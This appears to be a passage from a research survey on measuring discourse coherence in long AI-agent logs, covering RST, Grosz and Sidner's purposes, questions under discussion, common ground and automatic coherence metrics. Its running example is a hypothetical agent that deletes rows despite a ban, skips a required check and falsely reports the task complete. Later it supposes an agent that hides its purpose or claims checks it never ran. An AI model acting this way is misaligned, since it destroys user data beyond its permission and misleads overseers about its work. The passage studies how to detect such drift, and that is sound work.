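This is a good defence of trees as a theory of rhetorical relations, though Egg and Redeker examined only a small part of the collection. Wolf and Gibson had already objected to the general approach of keeping a tree and recording the extra links separately. They argue that the tree and the separate record would represent the same kind of information, with no clear way to decide which links belong in each.

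The type of these links matters less for checking a log. A reviewer would want to connect the instruction to move the table (1a) with U2, and the ban on deletion (1c) with U5. As in the passage about schools, these links cross because the text lists several aims and then takes them up again in the same order. Long instructions followed by a long report will produce many such crossings. An analysis that excludes these links because they depend on reference leaves out what the reviewer needs most. Commentary on the RST site acknowledges a similar loss in a text by Mother Teresa. One of the text's key relationships is an analogy between smiling at one's husband and smiling at Jesus, and none of the site's three analyses represents it.

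Zeldes and colleagues offer a compromise called Enhanced Rhetorical Structure Theory, which keeps the usual tree and adds secondary links. These may cross other links or give a second relation to units that already have one. Because annotators already find it hard to agree on relations, a secondary link needs a clear signal in the text. The signal can be a connective that the tree doesn't account for, such as "but", or one of a few grammatical patterns, such as reported speech. In 213 English documents from 12 genres, secondary links made up 3.37% of all relations. Annotators agreed on about 41% of them even after the guidelines improved, compared with about 57% for ordinary RST relations.

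Requiring a signal keeps the annotation manageable, but it rules out the link between 1c and U5, because no connective joins them and the repeated word "row" isn't enough. An agent could supply a signal by writing "but this breaks the rule about deleting rows", but it would then have reported its own mistake, and the reviewer would hardly need the link.

### Content and intention

RST has another difficulty that extra links only partly solve. Some of its relations, such as Cause, concern what the text describes, while others, such as Evidence, concern the writer's intended effect on the reader. Moore and Pollack (1992), in *A Problem for RST*, call these informational and intentional relations, and argue that two statements often have one of each. RST allows only one of the two labels. Their example is "George Bush supports big business. He's sure to veto House Bill 1711." Supporting big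 business is a cause of the veto, and mentioning it also helps convince the listener that the veto will happen.

Mann and Thompson answered that the analyst should choose the relation that fits the speaker's purpose. Moore and Pollack replied that every statement ultimately has such a purpose, so an analyst who followed this rule strictly would record only intentional relations and leave out the causes.

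The two kinds of relation can also produce different trees. Suppose someone says, "Come home by 5:00. Then we can go to the hardware store before it closes. That way we can finish the bookshelves tonight." In terms of content, the main point is finishing the bookshelves, and the other two statements are conditions for it. But if the speaker is planning a surprise party, the main point is coming home by 5:00, and the speaker mentions the store and the bookshelves only to persuade the listener. Enhanced RST can record both sets of relations, but it allows only one choice of nucleus, so it can't represent both main points.

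The same division appears in the example log. In content, U5 solves the problem in U3 and U4, and the tree records it as a solution. But U1 contains no request for a faster server, and a relation based on content alone would not show that the clean-up served none of the purposes in the instructions.

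## How do theories of purposes and open questions describe a long task?

To show that nobody asked for the clean-up, a theory has to represent what the user wanted. *Attention, Intentions, and the Structure of Discourse* (Grosz and Sidner, 1986) centres its account on purposes. Barbara Grosz also helped create centering, which leaves global coherence to this companion theory. The 1986 theory generalizes earlier work on people carrying out a task together, and that setting is closer to an agent's job than edited news text is.

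### Purposes and the focus stack

Grosz and Sidner divide a discourse into segments, which can contain smaller segments. Each segment has a discourse purpose, an intention that the speaker wants the listener to recognize. A compliment works only if the listener recognizes it as a compliment, whereas a shout of "boo" can frighten someone who doesn't know what the speaker intended. Private aims, such as wanting to impress the listener, don't count as discourse purposes.

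There is no fixed list of purposes. A speaker may want Ruth to fix a flat tire, or to believe that a campfire has started. The structure comes from two relations between purposes:

- Purpose A *dominates* purpose B if achieving B is part of how the speaker intends to achieve A.
- Purpose A *satisfaction-precedes* purpose B if someone has to achieve A before B.

In one of their examples, an expert tells an apprentice to remove a flywheel by loosening two screws and pulling it off. The apprentice can find only one screw, and eventually realizes he has been looking at the wrong wheel. Then his tool turns out to be awkward to use. The wheel still won't come off after the screws are loose, so the expert recommends a wheelpuller and explains how to use it.

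The purpose of removing the flywheel dominates three of the apprentice's purposes: finding the missing screw, getting a better tool and learning how to get the wheel off. The last of these dominates the expert's purpose of teaching him to use the wheelpuller. A general plan for removing a flywheel would probably not mention a missing screw or an awkward tool, but solving these problems still contributes to the task.

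The theory also models attention with a stack, a list in which items are added and removed only at the top. Each segment has a focus space that contains its purpose and the entities in focus. When a new segment serves the current purpose, its space is pushed onto the stack, and it is removed once the new segment's purpose is achieved. The stack is empty when a discourse ends normally. While the expert explains the wheelpuller, the stack contains three spaces, whose purposes are, from bottom to top, removing the flywheel, getting it off the shaft and using the wheelpuller. The expert then mentions "the screw in the center". The apprentice had been talking about two other screws, but the phrase refers to the wheelpuller's large central screw because the wheelpuller is in the top space.

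### The purposes in the example log

In the log about the customer table, the main purpose is to do the job described in U1. This purpose dominates the purposes of moving the table and checking it, and the move has to come before the check.

The purpose of U3 is harder to identify, because "Server B is slow" only states a fact. Grosz and Sidner discuss a similar case in the flywheel conversation. When the apprentice says he is having trouble getting the wheel off, he wants the expert to believe him, but he also wants to know what to do about it. The clean-up in U5 suggests that the purpose of the segment starting at U3 is to make server B fast.

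| Utterance | Change to the stack | Purposes on the stack, from the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| U1 | Push "do the job" | do the job |
| U2 | Push "move the customer table", then pop it | do the job |
| U3 | Push "make server B fast" | do the job, make server B fast |
| U4 | None | do the job, make server B fast |
| U5 | Push "shrink the log table" | do the job, make server B fast, shrink the log table |
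| U6, "It is now small" | Pop "shrink the log table" | do the job, make server B fast |
| U6, "the task is complete" | The agent claims to have done the job | do the job, make server B fast |

"Make server B fast" stays on the stack because no utterance reports that the server got faster. The agent announces that the whole job is complete while this purpose is still open above the purpose of the whole job. "Check the customer table" never goes onto the stack.

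Grosz and Sidner would probably call the passage about the slow server a digression. A digression serves no earlier purpose, but it shares an entity with the segment it interrupts. In their example, people are discussing Bill's role in a company when someone says "speaking of Bill" and mentions that he came to dinner last week. In the log, the shared entity is server B, which is also why the passage counts as smooth under centering. Speakers usually end a digression with a phrase such as "anyway" or "getting back to", but the agent goes straight from the small log table to its claim of success.

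Grosz and Sidner conjecture that a discourse is coherent only when all the participants share its purpose and every utterance contributes to that purpose, directly or indirectly. By this standard, the log is incoherent from U3 onwards, even though its transitions are smooth and its rhetorical tree is complete.

But the passage may not be a digression. If server B was too slow to run the check, speeding it up would serve the job, just as finding a better tool helped to remove the flywheel. The log doesn't show whether the server was too slow, and only someone who knows the servers could decide. An unexpected purpose is therefore a reason to investigate rather than proof of goal drift. The missing check and the deleted rows are faults whether or not the passage is a digression.

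### Questions under discussion

Craige Roberts describes discourse in terms of questions instead of purposes. *Information structure in discourse* (Roberts 2012, first circulated in 1996) treats conversation as a cooperative game in which people try to find out how things are. They break this broad question into smaller ones, often without saying them aloud. The one they are currently addressing is called the question under discussion.

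Roberts defines a question by the set of statements that someone must judge true or false to answer it. If Mary could have invited only Alice and Grace, the question "Who did Mary invite?" corresponds to two statements, "Mary invited Alice" and "Mary invited Grace". A partial answer settles at least one of them, and a complete answer settles both. "Mary didn't invite Grace" is a partial answer, while "nobody" is a complete one.

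The participants put the questions they accept onto a stack. An assertion is relevant if it at least partly answers the top question, and a new question is relevant if it is part of a strategy for answering the top question. A question leaves the stack when the participants have a complete answer or decide that they can't get one.

A question can also stop being open because a broader question no longer depends on it. Suppose people are discussing what seafood John will eat, and someone asks whether he is allergic to clams. If the reply is that John keeps kosher, they know he won't eat clams and no longer need to find out about the allergy. So an unanswered question is a problem only if a broader question still depends on the answer.

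U1 is an order, and Roberts largely leaves orders aside. However, Roberts does say that accepting an order commits the hearer to a goal, and that people's goals influence which questions they take up. The user who wrote U1 would presumably want to know which of the three instructions the agent carried out. This question corresponds to three statements:

- The customer table moved to server B.
- Somebody checked it there.
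- Nobody deleted any rows.

Three statements that can each be true or false normally give eight combinations. But nobody could check the table on server B if it wasn't there, which rules out two and leaves six. The log then narrows them down as follows:

| Utterance | Combinations left | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| U1 | 6 | The question is open |
| U2 | 4 | The table moved |
| U3 and U4 | 4 | Neither answers any part of the question |
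| U5 | 2 | Rows are gone |

The two remaining combinations differ only in whether somebody checked the table. This question is still open at U6, the announcement of completion. U6 also implies that all three statements are true, a combination that U5 has already ruled out. This is the first analysis of the log to show both faults. The missing check appears as an open question, and the deletion appears as a contradiction.

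It also passes a test that centering failed. If the agent had reported that the customer table had passed its checks and that every table had kept its rows, only one combination would remain, and the claim of completion would match it.

However, a reader who accepts "the task is complete" has an answer to the whole question. If the log lacked U5, nothing in it would contradict this claim, and every question would leave the stack, including the one about the check. A measure would need a stricter rule than Roberts's, under which a general claim of success does not answer the specific questions it covers.

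In other cases the rule about relevance may already be too strict. *Discourse-level information structure and the challenge of metadiscursives* argues that the rule makes false predictions about metadiscursive utterances, which are about the discourse itself. An agent's announcement that it will now summarize its progress could be one of these, and reporting it as drift would be a mistake.

### Common ground and commitments

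Both theories assume that the participants keep track of what they have established. The participants' common ground is the information that they all take for granted and expect each other to take for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives an example in which Betty tells Fred and Barney that she will be in town tomorrow. If she emails them separately, both men know about her visit, but neither knows that the other does. If she sends one message to both, her visit becomes common ground between the two men.

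Philosophers disagree about what common ground consists of. In the simplest version of the account in *Common Ground* (Stalnaker, 2002), something is common ground when everyone believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. This is hard to apply to an agent because it is unclear what a language model believes. In a long task, U1 may also have dropped out of the model's context window, so only the user still takes the instructions for granted.

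Another view in the encyclopedia avoids this problem by building common ground from commitments. If Barney tells Betty "I'll feed the cat", he commits to her that he will. A commitment has a person who holds it, a person it is owed to, and a content. Barney would presumably still be committed if he forgot about the cat, and an agent's commitments likewise needn't lapse when the instructions leave its context window.

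The agent in the log never says that it will follow U1. But Grosz and Sidner assume that, in cooperative conversation, people adopt the goals that others give them unless they object. On this assumption the agent has three commitments:

| Commitment to the user | Status at the end of the log |
|---|---|
| Move the customer table to server B | Fulfilled, according to U2 |
| Check it there | Outstanding |
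| Delete no rows anywhere | Broken, according to U5 |

A record of commitments suits the ban on deletion better than a stack of purposes does. The ban applies until the job ends, so the agent can't finish it and pop it from the stack as it would a step. The same record can hold assertions, which the agent may not later contradict without a correction. U6 contradicts U5 without correcting it.

The psychologist Herbert Clark has studied how people make sure that something is common ground, a process called grounding. In a conversation quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Roger asks Nina whether she and her husband have a car. She asks "Have a car?" and answers "No" only after he says "Yeah". People check in this way until they understand each other "well enough for current purposes", in Clark's phrase.

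An agent that works alone for hours gets no such feedback. It is more like a newspaper reporter, who has to guess what readers know and will understand. The user's silence after U5 doesn't mean they have accepted the deletion, since they may not have read the log yet.

### Difficulties in practice

The purpose "make server B fast" appears nowhere in the log, so the analyst has to infer it. Grosz and Sidner list three sources of evidence: signal words such as "first" and "anyway", the apparent intention behind each utterance, and knowledge of the subject. Each usually gives only part of the answer, so the analyst has to combine them. In one of their examples, a customer asks someone to arrange a trip, then adds that they fly with only one airline and that prices go up tomorrow. Both additions are statements of fact, but the first limits which flights to book and the second affects only when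 to book.

A segment can also have several purposes. The clean-up might have been meant to save disk space as well as time. Grosz and Sidner assume one main purpose per segment to keep the theory simple, but expect this assumption to prove too strong.

Different analysts may therefore produce different structures. In 1986, Grosz and Sidner knew of very little research on whether people agree about where segments begin and end. Bill Mann had told them that several people divided a set of dialogues in roughly the same way and disagreed only about utterances at the boundaries.

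More recent evidence on questions is less encouraging. In *QUDSIM*, a study that uses questions to compare the structures of texts, Namuduri, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked linguistics students to find the sentences that answered given questions. The overlap between two students' choices, measured as the number of sentences both chose divided by the number either chose, averaged only 0.45, or 0.56 for longer segments. The students knew the theory and didn't have to write the questions themselves. But the questions were broad ones about stories, obituaries and blog posts. People would probably agree more often about which lines answer a much narrower question, such as "Was the customer table checked?"

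Plans can also change for good reasons. The user might decide halfway through that deleting old log rows is fine, and the clean-up would then not break any commitment. The record would need a way to cancel the ban, but in Roberts's formal model the common ground never loses information. Roberts acknowledges that real discourse doesn't always work like this and sets the problem aside. A measure for agent logs would need to allow for such cancellations and record who made each change, because an agent that could cancel its own instructions would never count as drifting.

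A missing statement is weaker evidence than a contradiction. The apprentice never says that he picked up a wrench and fitted it to the screws, but he must have, and the expert can assume that he did. Similarly, a trusting reader of the log might assume that the agent checked the table without saying so. A stricter rule seems reasonable for steps that the instructions name. In a real agent log, an unmentioned check should also leave a command and a result that a reviewer could find.

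Both theories also assume that speakers cooperate. Roberts contrasts conversation with competitive games, in which players hide their strategies. An agent that wanted to hide its purpose could describe the clean-up as preparation for the check. It could also write "The customer table passed its checks" without running any. This sentence would close the open question and mark the commitment as fulfilled, and only the tool results could show that it was false.

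## How accurate are automatic measures of discourse coherence?

A log of several thousand lines is too long to analyse by hand, so a program has to find the entities and relations in the text and turn them into a score that agrees with readers' judgments of it. Researchers have tested both steps, but almost always on texts no longer than a page or two.

### The shuffle test

For more than a decade, researchers usually tested coherence measures by having them tell original documents from shuffled copies. Barzilay and Lapata introduced this shuffle test along with the entity grid, and later programs reached about 93% accuracy on a standard set of *Wall Street Journal* articles. In *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?*, Laban, Dai and colleagues (2021) raised the record to 97.8% by training RoBERTa, a general-purpose language model, on original and shuffled articles. The training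 took about ten minutes on a single graphics chip.

Laban and colleagues doubted that this result had much to do with coherence. A model trained on shuffled text can learn to spot signs of shuffling, perhaps a pronoun in the opening sentence, without learning how a good text fits together. They also cited Mohiuddin and colleagues, who found that trained models that improved on the shuffle test did not necessarily improve at practical tasks, such as ranking machine-written summaries.

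They therefore tested only models that had never trained on shuffled text. A language model can assign a probability to any document, so the less probable version was taken to be the shuffled one. GPT-2 medium, a model from 2019, was right 92.9% of the time across news articles, US bills and Reddit posts. But accuracy on the news articles varied erratically with model size. A smaller GPT-2 did slightly worse than guessing, and a larger one scored 18 points below the medium one.

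They also made the test harder by shuffling blocks of sentences. In a block of five, most sentences still follow from the ones before them, and only the transitions between blocks are wrong. People's accuracy on news articles was 97.5% with single sentences and 94% with blocks of five, though the larger blocks took them longer. GPT-2 medium's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 77.9% on average, and to 53.8% on the Reddit posts. Current models are far stronger and might close this gap. Still, the harder test is closer to the problem with long outputs, where each passage may read well even if the passages don't belong together.

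Another problem is that a shuffled text may still be coherent, as Beyer, Loáiciga and Schlangen (2021) found in *Is Incoherence Surprising?*. When they shuffled whole five-sentence stories, GPT-2 gave the original the higher probability 86% of the time. When they shuffled only the first four sentences and compared the probability of the last one, it was higher in the original order only 50% of the time, the same as guessing. In some of the shuffled stories, the last sentence still followed sensibly from the sentence now before it. The test counts it as an error when the model gives these versions the higher probability, even though there is little wrong with the text.

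When a model correctly identifies the shuffled copy of a text, we can't tell whether a pronoun, a connective or the order of events gave it away. Beyer and colleagues therefore built tests that each disrupt one source of coherence. In one test, they replaced a pronoun with the full phrase it stood for, as in "you can't see the man at the top of the ladder yet". GPT-2 preferred the pronoun in 53% of the news examples and 42% of the fiction examples. So a model can do well at detecting shuffled stories but show no sign of the preference for pronouns that centering theory describes.

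### Agreement with human ratings

A more direct test compares a program's ratings with people's. Liu and Strube (2025), in *Joint Modeling of Entities and Discourse Relations for Coherence Assessment*, used three collections for this:

- GCDC has 4,800 forum posts, business reviews, emails from the company Enron and emails from Hillary Clinton's office. Experts rated each text's coherence as low, medium or high.
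- CoheSentia has 483 stories by GPT-3, an early large language model. People rated them from 1 to 5, and Liu and Strube merged the ratings into three levels because more than half of the stories had a 5.
- The TOEFL collection has about 12,100 essays on eight topics, with a low, medium or high grade for each. The grades are for the essays as a whole, so they are only indirect evidence about coherence.

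Their method combines the two families of theory that most earlier programs used separately. One program finds the nouns and coreference links in a text, and two sentences get an entity link if they share a noun or refer to the same entity. A parser then gives each pair of neighbouring sentences a relation from the Penn Discourse Treebank or marks the pair as unrelated. Pairs with a relation get a relation link.

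One of their examples shows why it is useful to track both entities and relations. In it, John plans to leave Berlin but runs into a citywide strike. The roads are blocked, and buses and trains are cancelled. So he can't get to the airport. The sentence about the roads mentions nothing from the sentence before, so only a relation connects them, with the blocked roads being an instance of what the strike did. If the last sentence were about Maria instead of John, the relations might all still hold, and only tracking the entities would reveal the problem.

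Liu and Strube gave these links to language models in two ways. The first adds a small neural network that processes the sentences, entities and relations as one sequence. Each item is labelled with the positions of the sentences it belongs to, and the network represents each sentence using only the other sentences and that sentence's own links. The second lists the links in the prompt, for example "(s3, result, s4)", and instructs the model to consider them before choosing a level. The table gives the percentage of texts for which the model's choice matched the level people assigned, first from the text alone and then with both kinds of link.

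| Setting | GCDC | CoheSentia | TOEFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa with added network | 60.1 → 63.2 | 60.6 → 66.2 | 75.1 → 78.7 |
| Llama 8B with added network | 59.3 → 63.2 | 63.1 → 69.1 | 74.2 → 77.8 |
| Llama 8B, prompt only | 41.8 → 46.9 | 50.1 → 53.8 | 51.4 → 57.5 |
| Llama 8B, prompt after training | 59.0 → 61.3 | 65.0 → 67.3 | 77.1 → 78.4 |
| Llama 70B, prompt only | 49.6 → 54.8 | 55.1 → 57.6 | 55.9 → 60.8 |

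(The 41.8 is the mean of the scores for the four kinds of text. The paper prints an average of 40.88, which doesn't match them.)

The links improved scores in every setting, by 1.3 to 6.1 points. In most settings, relations alone helped slightly more than entities alone, and the two together did best. Listing the links in the prompt helped less after training, and Liu and Strube suspect that a trained model already picks up some of the same signals from the text.

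The most encouraging result, which these averages don't show, came from a TOEFL topic where more than 90% of the essays had a medium or high grade. Llama with the added network recognised 66.7% of the low-graded essays from the text alone and 81.2% when it also had the links, while its accuracy on the high-graded essays hardly changed. A developer looking for a few bad logs among many good ones would care most about this kind of gain.

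The same system is less accurate on kinds of text it wasn't trained on. When trained only on the Enron emails, it judged 53.8% of the other GCDC texts correctly, compared with roughly 64% when the training and test texts were of the same kind. The links still helped, since using the text alone gave 47.5%. But agent logs differ more from any of these collections than business emails differ from restaurant reviews, so a measure trained on these collections would probably need retraining on logs.

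DiscoScore (Zhao, Strube and Eger, 2023) was an earlier attempt to build centering theory into a measure based on a language model. According to Liu and Strube, its scores correlated highly with human judgements of coherence and factual consistency. Systems that write well-connected text may also make fewer factual errors, so the correlation with factual consistency doesn't show that a measure of connection can detect contradictions.

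### Comparing whole collections

*Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHORD, which compares a collection of machine-written texts with a collection of human-written ones instead of rating single texts. CHORD puts each text into a prompt for a language model to sum up the text in one word, considering its coherence and the order of its ideas. It then takes the list of 5,120 numbers that the model computes internally at the end of the prompt, rather than the word itself, and treats the list as a point in space.

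The score then depends on how far apart the two clouds of points are. Two points a distance *d* apart have a similarity of exp(−*d*²/2σ²), where σ is the typical distance between human-written texts. CHORD adds the average similarity within the machine-written collection to the average within the human one, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the collections. The result is zero if the two clouds coincide.

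To test the measure, Liu and colleagues damaged 500 human-written passages in nine ways. They introduced contradictions, reversed causes, broken transitions and changes of topic. They also shuffled sentences, shuffled words, repeated sentences, and inserted sentences from other documents or from a different kind of language model. As a control, they paraphrased the passages without changing the meaning, because a good measure should change more after damage than after a paraphrase.

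The table shows some results for the heaviest damage. Each number is the change in a measure's score divided by how much that score normally varies between two sets of human-written texts.

| Measure | Paraphrase | Contradiction | Reversed cause | Shuffled sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under GPT-2 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 7.4 |
| MAUVE, an older comparison of collections | 27.3 | 27.6 | 23.1 | 24.5 |
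| LLM judge, rating from 0 to 10 | 0.3 | 16.2 | 9.5 | 28.1 |
| G-Eval, an LLM judge with a detailed rubric | 0.6 | 9.9 | 5.2 | 41.4 |
| CHORD | 6.0 | 84.3 | 25.6 | 358 |

The probability of a text did very well on the shuffle test but is useless for detecting contradictions, because a passage can contradict itself in ordinary words. MAUVE changes by about the same amount whether an edit contradicts the passage or just rewords it. CHORD distinguished all nine kinds of damage from paraphrasing when the damage was heavy. With lighter damage it missed some cases, and reversed causes were the hardest to detect consistently. Several versions of CHORD that used smaller language models missed some contradictions or reversed causes even with the heaviest damage.

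Liu and colleagues also compared CHORD's ranking of eight GPT-2 set-ups with a ranking from 3,240 human comparisons. The rank correlation was 0.98 for whether the text made sense. This is impressive, but it comes from only eight systems, and ranking them by the probability of the text already gave a correlation of 0.88.

CHORD would have limited use for evaluating agents. A developer could use it to compare hundreds of logs from two versions of an agent, but the score wouldn't identify which logs were bad. CHORD also needs a reference collection of good texts, and there are no human-written agent logs to serve as one.

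### LLM judges

The two LLM judges in the table used the same language model as CHORD, Qwen3.5-27B, so comparing them with CHORD is fair. CHORD's score changed more when a text was damaged, as Liu and colleagues emphasise, but the judges' scores hardly changed after a paraphrase. For contradictions, the change from damage was about 54 times the change from a paraphrase for the simple judge, and 14 times for CHORD. The judges also detected all nine kinds of damage, and unlike CHORD they rate each passage.

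An average over hundreds of passages can shift reliably even if many of the individual ratings are poor. In Liu and Strube's experiments, Llama models were prompted to assign each text one of three coherence levels. Given only the text, they matched the human level about 42% to 56% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. These models were fairly weak by current standards, and the larger one did better in every collection. Liu and Strube also cite a 2023 study by Naismith and colleagues in which GPT-4's coherence ratings were comparable to those of human annotators.

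Absolute ratings are also hard to interpret. The simple judge gave human-written web text an average of only 3.96 out of 10, perhaps because Liu and colleagues had packed it into blocks of exactly 512 tokens. The judge still ranked the human text above every model's output.

The list of links improved the prompted Llama 70B by 2.5 to 4.8 points on CoheSentia and TOEFL and by 5.1 on GCDC. This is the most relevant result for comparing discourse theory with LLM judges, because it shows that an explicit analysis supplied information the model had not extracted from the text. The gains were smaller after training, which suggests that a stronger judge might already extract this information without the list.

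### Finding the structure of a text

On newspaper text similar to its training data, Liu and Strube's parser is right about 89.6% of relations with a written connective but only 67.8% of those without one. RST parsing is harder still, because it requires a tree for the whole document.

A tree with *n* elementary discourse units has *n* − 1 joins. The strictest common score for such a tree, "Full", is the F1 score for joins that cover the same stretch of text, have the same nucleus and have the same relation as in the human analyst's tree.

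The log about the customer table has nine units and therefore eight joins. Suppose a parser makes one mistake, joining "It is now small" to "the task is complete" first because they are in the same sentence. It then treats the whole sentence as the result of the clean-up, and the report from U2 onwards as a simple sequence of events.

| Join in the human tree | Same stretch of text? | All three right? |
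|---|---|---|
| 1a (move) and 1b (check) | Yes | Yes |
| 1a–1b and 1c (no deletions) | Yes | Yes |
| U3 (server slow) and U4 (large log table) | Yes | Yes |
| U5 (old rows lost) and 6a (now small) | No | No |
| U3–U4 and U5–6a | No | No |
| U2 (table moved) and U3–6a | No | No |
| U2–6a and 6b (task complete) | Yes | No |
| U1 and U2–6b | Yes | Yes |

The Full score is 4/8, or 50 out of 100. One wrong attachment removed half the points because it changes the extent of every larger span up to the one that covers the whole report.

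Real parsers average about this much. *Worth Their Weights?* (Gessler and Zeldes, 2026) compared parsers on newswire and on a mixture of 16 written and spoken genres. The parsers started from raw text, so they also had to divide it into discourse units.

| Parser | Units found (newswire) | Spans (newswire) | Full (newswire) | Full (mixed genres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, trained to write out the tree | 98.2 | 76.7 | 55.1 | 43.9 |
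| Ettin-400M, trained to choose each join | 96.7 | 75.2 | 52.5 | 46.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, prompted with five examples | 66.3 | 46.3 | 28.2 | 19.4 |

The best scores are 55.1 for newswire and 46.5 for the mixed genres. The two aren't strictly comparable, since the newswire has 18 relation labels and the mixed collection has 32. DeepSeek V4 Pro did much worse than Ettin, which is thousands of times smaller but trained on annotated trees. This was partly because DeepSeek wrote invalid trees for 9 of the 38 newswire documents, which each scored zero. But when Gessler and Zeldes forced another large model, Qwen 3.5 397B, to write valid trees, it scored only 24.0.

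Finding the units in newswire and joining two neighbouring units are almost solved problems. Given the correct units, every parser found 91% to 94% of the two-unit spans in the newswire. For spans of 9 to 16 units, the stronger parsers found 50.5% to 58.7%. In the mixed genres, with the nucleus and relation also required, they found only 7% to 19% of spans of 17 to 32 units. Parsers are therefore least accurate on the widest spans, which matter most for measuring long-range coherence because in a long log they connect a report to its instructions.

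Low scores partly reflect annotation conventions. Sediqin and Argamon (2026), in *RAG-RST*, asked a Llama model to label the relations between pairs of units. Showing it 50 similar pairs with the correct labels raised its F1 score for relations from 73.8 to 78.8 without any training. They argue that the model could already interpret the texts but lacked the annotators' conventions for distinguishing, for instance, Elaboration from Background. People also find these distinctions difficult, as the disagreements among Zeldes and colleagues' annotators show. Confusing these two labels may barely affect a consistency measure, but attaching a claim to the wrong passage can affect it a lot.

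Sediqin and Argamon report a Full score of 67.4 on the newswire, well above 55.1, but they use an older scoring method that counts the two parts of each join separately, including single units. This method would raise the share of correct spans in the parse of the example log from 5 out of 8 to 13 out of 16, because all nine single units would count as correct. The method may account for much of the higher score, so it isn't clear which parser is better.

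### Questions instead of parses

*DiscoTrack* avoids the problem of invalid trees by asking language models questions about a document. Bu, Levine and Zeldes (2025), in *DiscoTrack*, assembled the questions from annotated texts in 12 languages. They tried each model with and without worked examples. The following are GPT-5's better results:

| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Decide whether two expressions refer to the same entity | 73.2% |
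| Name the three most important entities (English only) | 59.3% |
| Choose the relation between two passages from 17 labels | 48.0% |
| Name the entity that the text mentions most often | 36.0% |
| Supply the connective that the text leaves out, if any | 23.3% |
| Count how often the text mentions an entity | 8.1% |

Some of these tasks are harder than they look. In the coreference task, Bu and colleagues took the incorrect pairs from another program's near-misses, so GPT-5 would score higher than 73.2% on ordinary pairs. The counting task accepts only the exact number, so 11 is wrong if the answer is 12. GPT-5 also now has much stronger successors.

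The counting result still matters for anyone who wants to compute an entity measure by prompting, because the best signs of importance in Zeldes and Lin's study, repetition and spread, both depend on finding an entity's mentions throughout a document. Listing the mentions with a dedicated coreference program and counting them with ordinary code is probably safer than asking a model for the total. A change to the prompt could also be mistaken for a change in the texts. In the relation task, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 38.4% when the prompt included worked examples.

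### Conversations that include actions

Parsers have done better on the Minecraft conversations, where Tomisaki and colleagues' trained parser reached an average F1 score of 0.79 in both English and Japanese. On chat from a board game, the scores were about 0.60. GPT-5.5 scored 0.41 on the Japanese Minecraft data with no examples and 0.72 with four complete conversations as examples, so a prompted model can get fairly close to a trained one on this data. The Japanese texts are machine translations of the English ones, which may be one reason the scores in the two languages are so similar.

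Scores vary widely between relations, which the averages don't show. The trained Japanese parser scored 0.90 for Result, the most common relation, and 0.75 for Correction, which would be valuable to detect in an agent log. It scored zero for Explanation, which had only 16 instances in the test data. In the example log, Explanation is the natural label for the link between the slow server and its large log table.

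Tomisaki and colleagues also tested what the parser relies on. For each new clause, the parser receives the earlier clauses and the relations among them. When they hid the words of the earlier clauses but kept the relations, the average score fell only from 0.81 to 0.75. When they kept the words and removed the relations, it fell to between 0.38 and 0.52, depending on the language and model. The parser was mostly continuing the pattern of earlier relation labels and made little use of what the earlier clauses said.

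In normal use, those earlier labels are the parser's own predictions, so one mistake can lead to others. In the Minecraft conversations, this lowered the parser's score only slightly, from 0.81 with the correct labels to 0.79 with its own. We don't know whether the loss stays small over thousands of clauses.

### Short texts and long logs

None of these collections resembles a long agent task in length.

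| Collection | Typical length |
|---|---|
| Stories in Beyer and colleagues' shuffle test | 5 sentences |
| Documents in Laban and colleagues' shuffle test | up to 20 sentences |
| CoheSentia stories | 122 words |
| GCDC texts | 157 to 191 words |
| TOEFL essays | 337 to 358 words |
| Passages that Liu and colleagues damaged | 100 to 400 words |
| Board-game conversations | about 13 units |
| Minecraft conversations | about 51 units |
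| Newswire for RST parsing | about 61 units |
| Mixed genres for RST parsing | about 117 units |

Liu and colleagues cut off their texts at 512 tokens. Models in Backlund and Petersson's vending simulation usually had 30,000 tokens of history, nearly 60 times as many. The texts with human ratings of coherence are among the shortest, so there is no direct evidence that any of these measures matches human judgments of a text as long as an agent log.

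### How parser errors affect a score

Parser errors matter less for some purposes, such as rating a whole text, than for others. Liu and Strube's links improved the ratings even though about a third of the relations without connectives were probably wrong. A rating for a whole text depends on many links, so random errors partly cancel out. A model trained on the parser's output can also learn how much weight to give it.

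Parser errors matter much more when we trace a particular chain of links, because every link must be right. None of the four steps from U2 to U6 in the example log has a connective between the sentences. If the parser labels each step correctly 67.8% of the time, and the errors are independent, the probability that it gets all four right is 0.678⁴, or about 21%. For a chain of 20 links, the probability is about 1 in 2,400.

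Longer logs also produce more false alarms. If a parser falsely reported a break in coherence at only 1% of the joins between messages, it would report about 20 false breaks in a log of 2,000 messages. A reviewer would have to check all of these to find a real break.

The errors aren't purely random, either. Gessler and Zeldes found that their parsers assigned the most common relations too often, especially Elaboration, and had more trouble when no connective signalled the relation. An agent that drifts from its task is unlikely to mark the change with a connective, so a parser would probably have more trouble there and might well label an unrelated job as an elaboration of the original one. The trained parsers that write out a tree must also produce a complete one, so they will attach the unrelated job somewhere even if it doesn't belong.

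Some parser errors could even improve a log's score. One consistency check using RST is to find each Evidence relation and judge whether the evidence supports the claim. With the correct tree for the example log, this check would flag "the task is complete", because there is no sign that anyone had checked the customer table. The mistaken parse omits that Evidence relation and makes the claim part of the result of the clean-up, so there would be nothing to check and the log would pass.

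## What do current tests of long outputs and long tasks measure?

Parsers and coreference programs make many mistakes, but a discourse measure built on them would still be useful if it caught failures that existing tests miss. Most existing tests ignore discourse structure. Some check whether an agent finished its task or how much money it made, while others count contradictions in a text or compare repeated attempts. Few show where in a long output the failure began, which a developer would need to know to fix the problem.

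### Reading more material for the same task

In early tests of long contexts, the model had to retrieve a fact hidden in a long document. These became known as "needle in a haystack" tests, after a 2023 version by Greg Kamradt. Zeng, Huang and He (2026), in *LOCA-bench*, point out that most long-context tests give the model all the text at the start or make it easy to retrieve. An agent has to decide what to look for, and its context grows as it works.

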